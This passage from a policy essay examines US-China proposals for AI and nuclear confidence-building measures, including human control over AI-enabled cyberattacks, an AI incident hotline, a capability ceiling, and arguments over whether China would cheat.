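Sisson argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants explicit red lines that stop AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare, and set up a military hotline for AI incidents. His most useful suggestion may be a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because without one, both governments could make the same promise but allow their AI systems very different degrees of autonomy.

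None of these measures limits how capable an AI system may be, and a country can adopt them regardless of how many chips it has. They extend a promise that Xi and Biden made about nuclear weapons. In these respects they fit China's record closely. They also share the weakness of its other declaratory measures, because a victim may not be able to tell whether a person or a program launched an attack. AsiaOne reports that neither government has publicly endorsed them.

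#### Warnings and terrorists

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the official AI dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures because they don't restrain either country's development or change the balance of AI power. Wu reports that China has persistently resisted even this kind of measure for nuclear weapons, preferring to build up its forces and keep them secret. Its quick agreement to an AI channel is therefore a small sign that it treats AI differently, though the sign is weaker because the channel has produced nothing so far.

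China may not answer a hotline call in a crisis. During the spy balloon incident of February 2023, the Chinese military did not connect a call from the American defence secretary. The political scientist Carla Freeman, quoted by AsiaOne, explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which can take days. Two automated systems could escalate a cyber exchange in minutes, so a useful hotline would require China to let junior officers speak for it. That would go against its long insistence on central control.

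Kimmel asked 13 people which subjects a government dialogue on AI could handle. Seven were former American officials who had negotiated with China, and six took part in unofficial talks on AI safety. The former officials thought a productive dialogue was more likely than not on only two of the twelve topics: nuclear risk and using AI to repair weaknesses in open-source software. When Kimmel combined feasibility with importance, talks on biological and similar weapons and on non-state groups also ranked near the top. The sample is tiny and drawn from his own contacts and their referrals, but the result resembles China's choice to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which did not limit its own arsenal. A similar choice on AI would demand more of China, because it could hardly keep a dangerous model from terrorists while letting anyone download it.

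#### A ceiling that the leader reaches first

American labs could stop at an agreed level while Chinese labs continued until they reached it. This would satisfy China's old demand that the strongest move first and let China catch up before it gave up anything. If Chinese labs are eight months behind and their progress does not slow, they would reach that level eight months after the American labs stopped.

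The United States would take a smaller risk than in a similar nuclear agreement. A country that has dismantled half its warheads needs years to replace them, but a lab that has stopped training can start again if the other side passes the ceiling. The difficulty would come when China caught up, because nothing in its nuclear record shows that it would stop there. It has never accepted a numerical limit, whatever its relative strength. McGuire rejects the related idea of loosening export controls so that China can catch up, because he thinks it would make American security depend on China's goodwill.

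Dodge and Hochberg believe China would sign AI limits and ignore them, while American courts would make American companies comply. As precedents they cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, the Soviet record on arms control, and China's conduct under trade agreements. McGuire also thinks China has a poor record of keeping arms control commitments, and that nobody could verify an AI agreement with it.

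The danger of cheating is real, but China's nuclear history does not fit a plan to sign treaties and then break them. A government that expected to gain from this would have signed more treaties. China stayed out of the Moscow test ban and, until 1992, the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2026 it also did not take an easy chance to endorse the American calls for a slowdown and then carry on as before.

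Much also depends on what the United States would lose if China cheated. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, opposes binding commitments. Its *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks, voluntary norms and a hotline because none of them requires either country to hold back its own progress in the hope that the other will do the same. China could gain little by breaking its word under this approach, but neither country would have to slow down.
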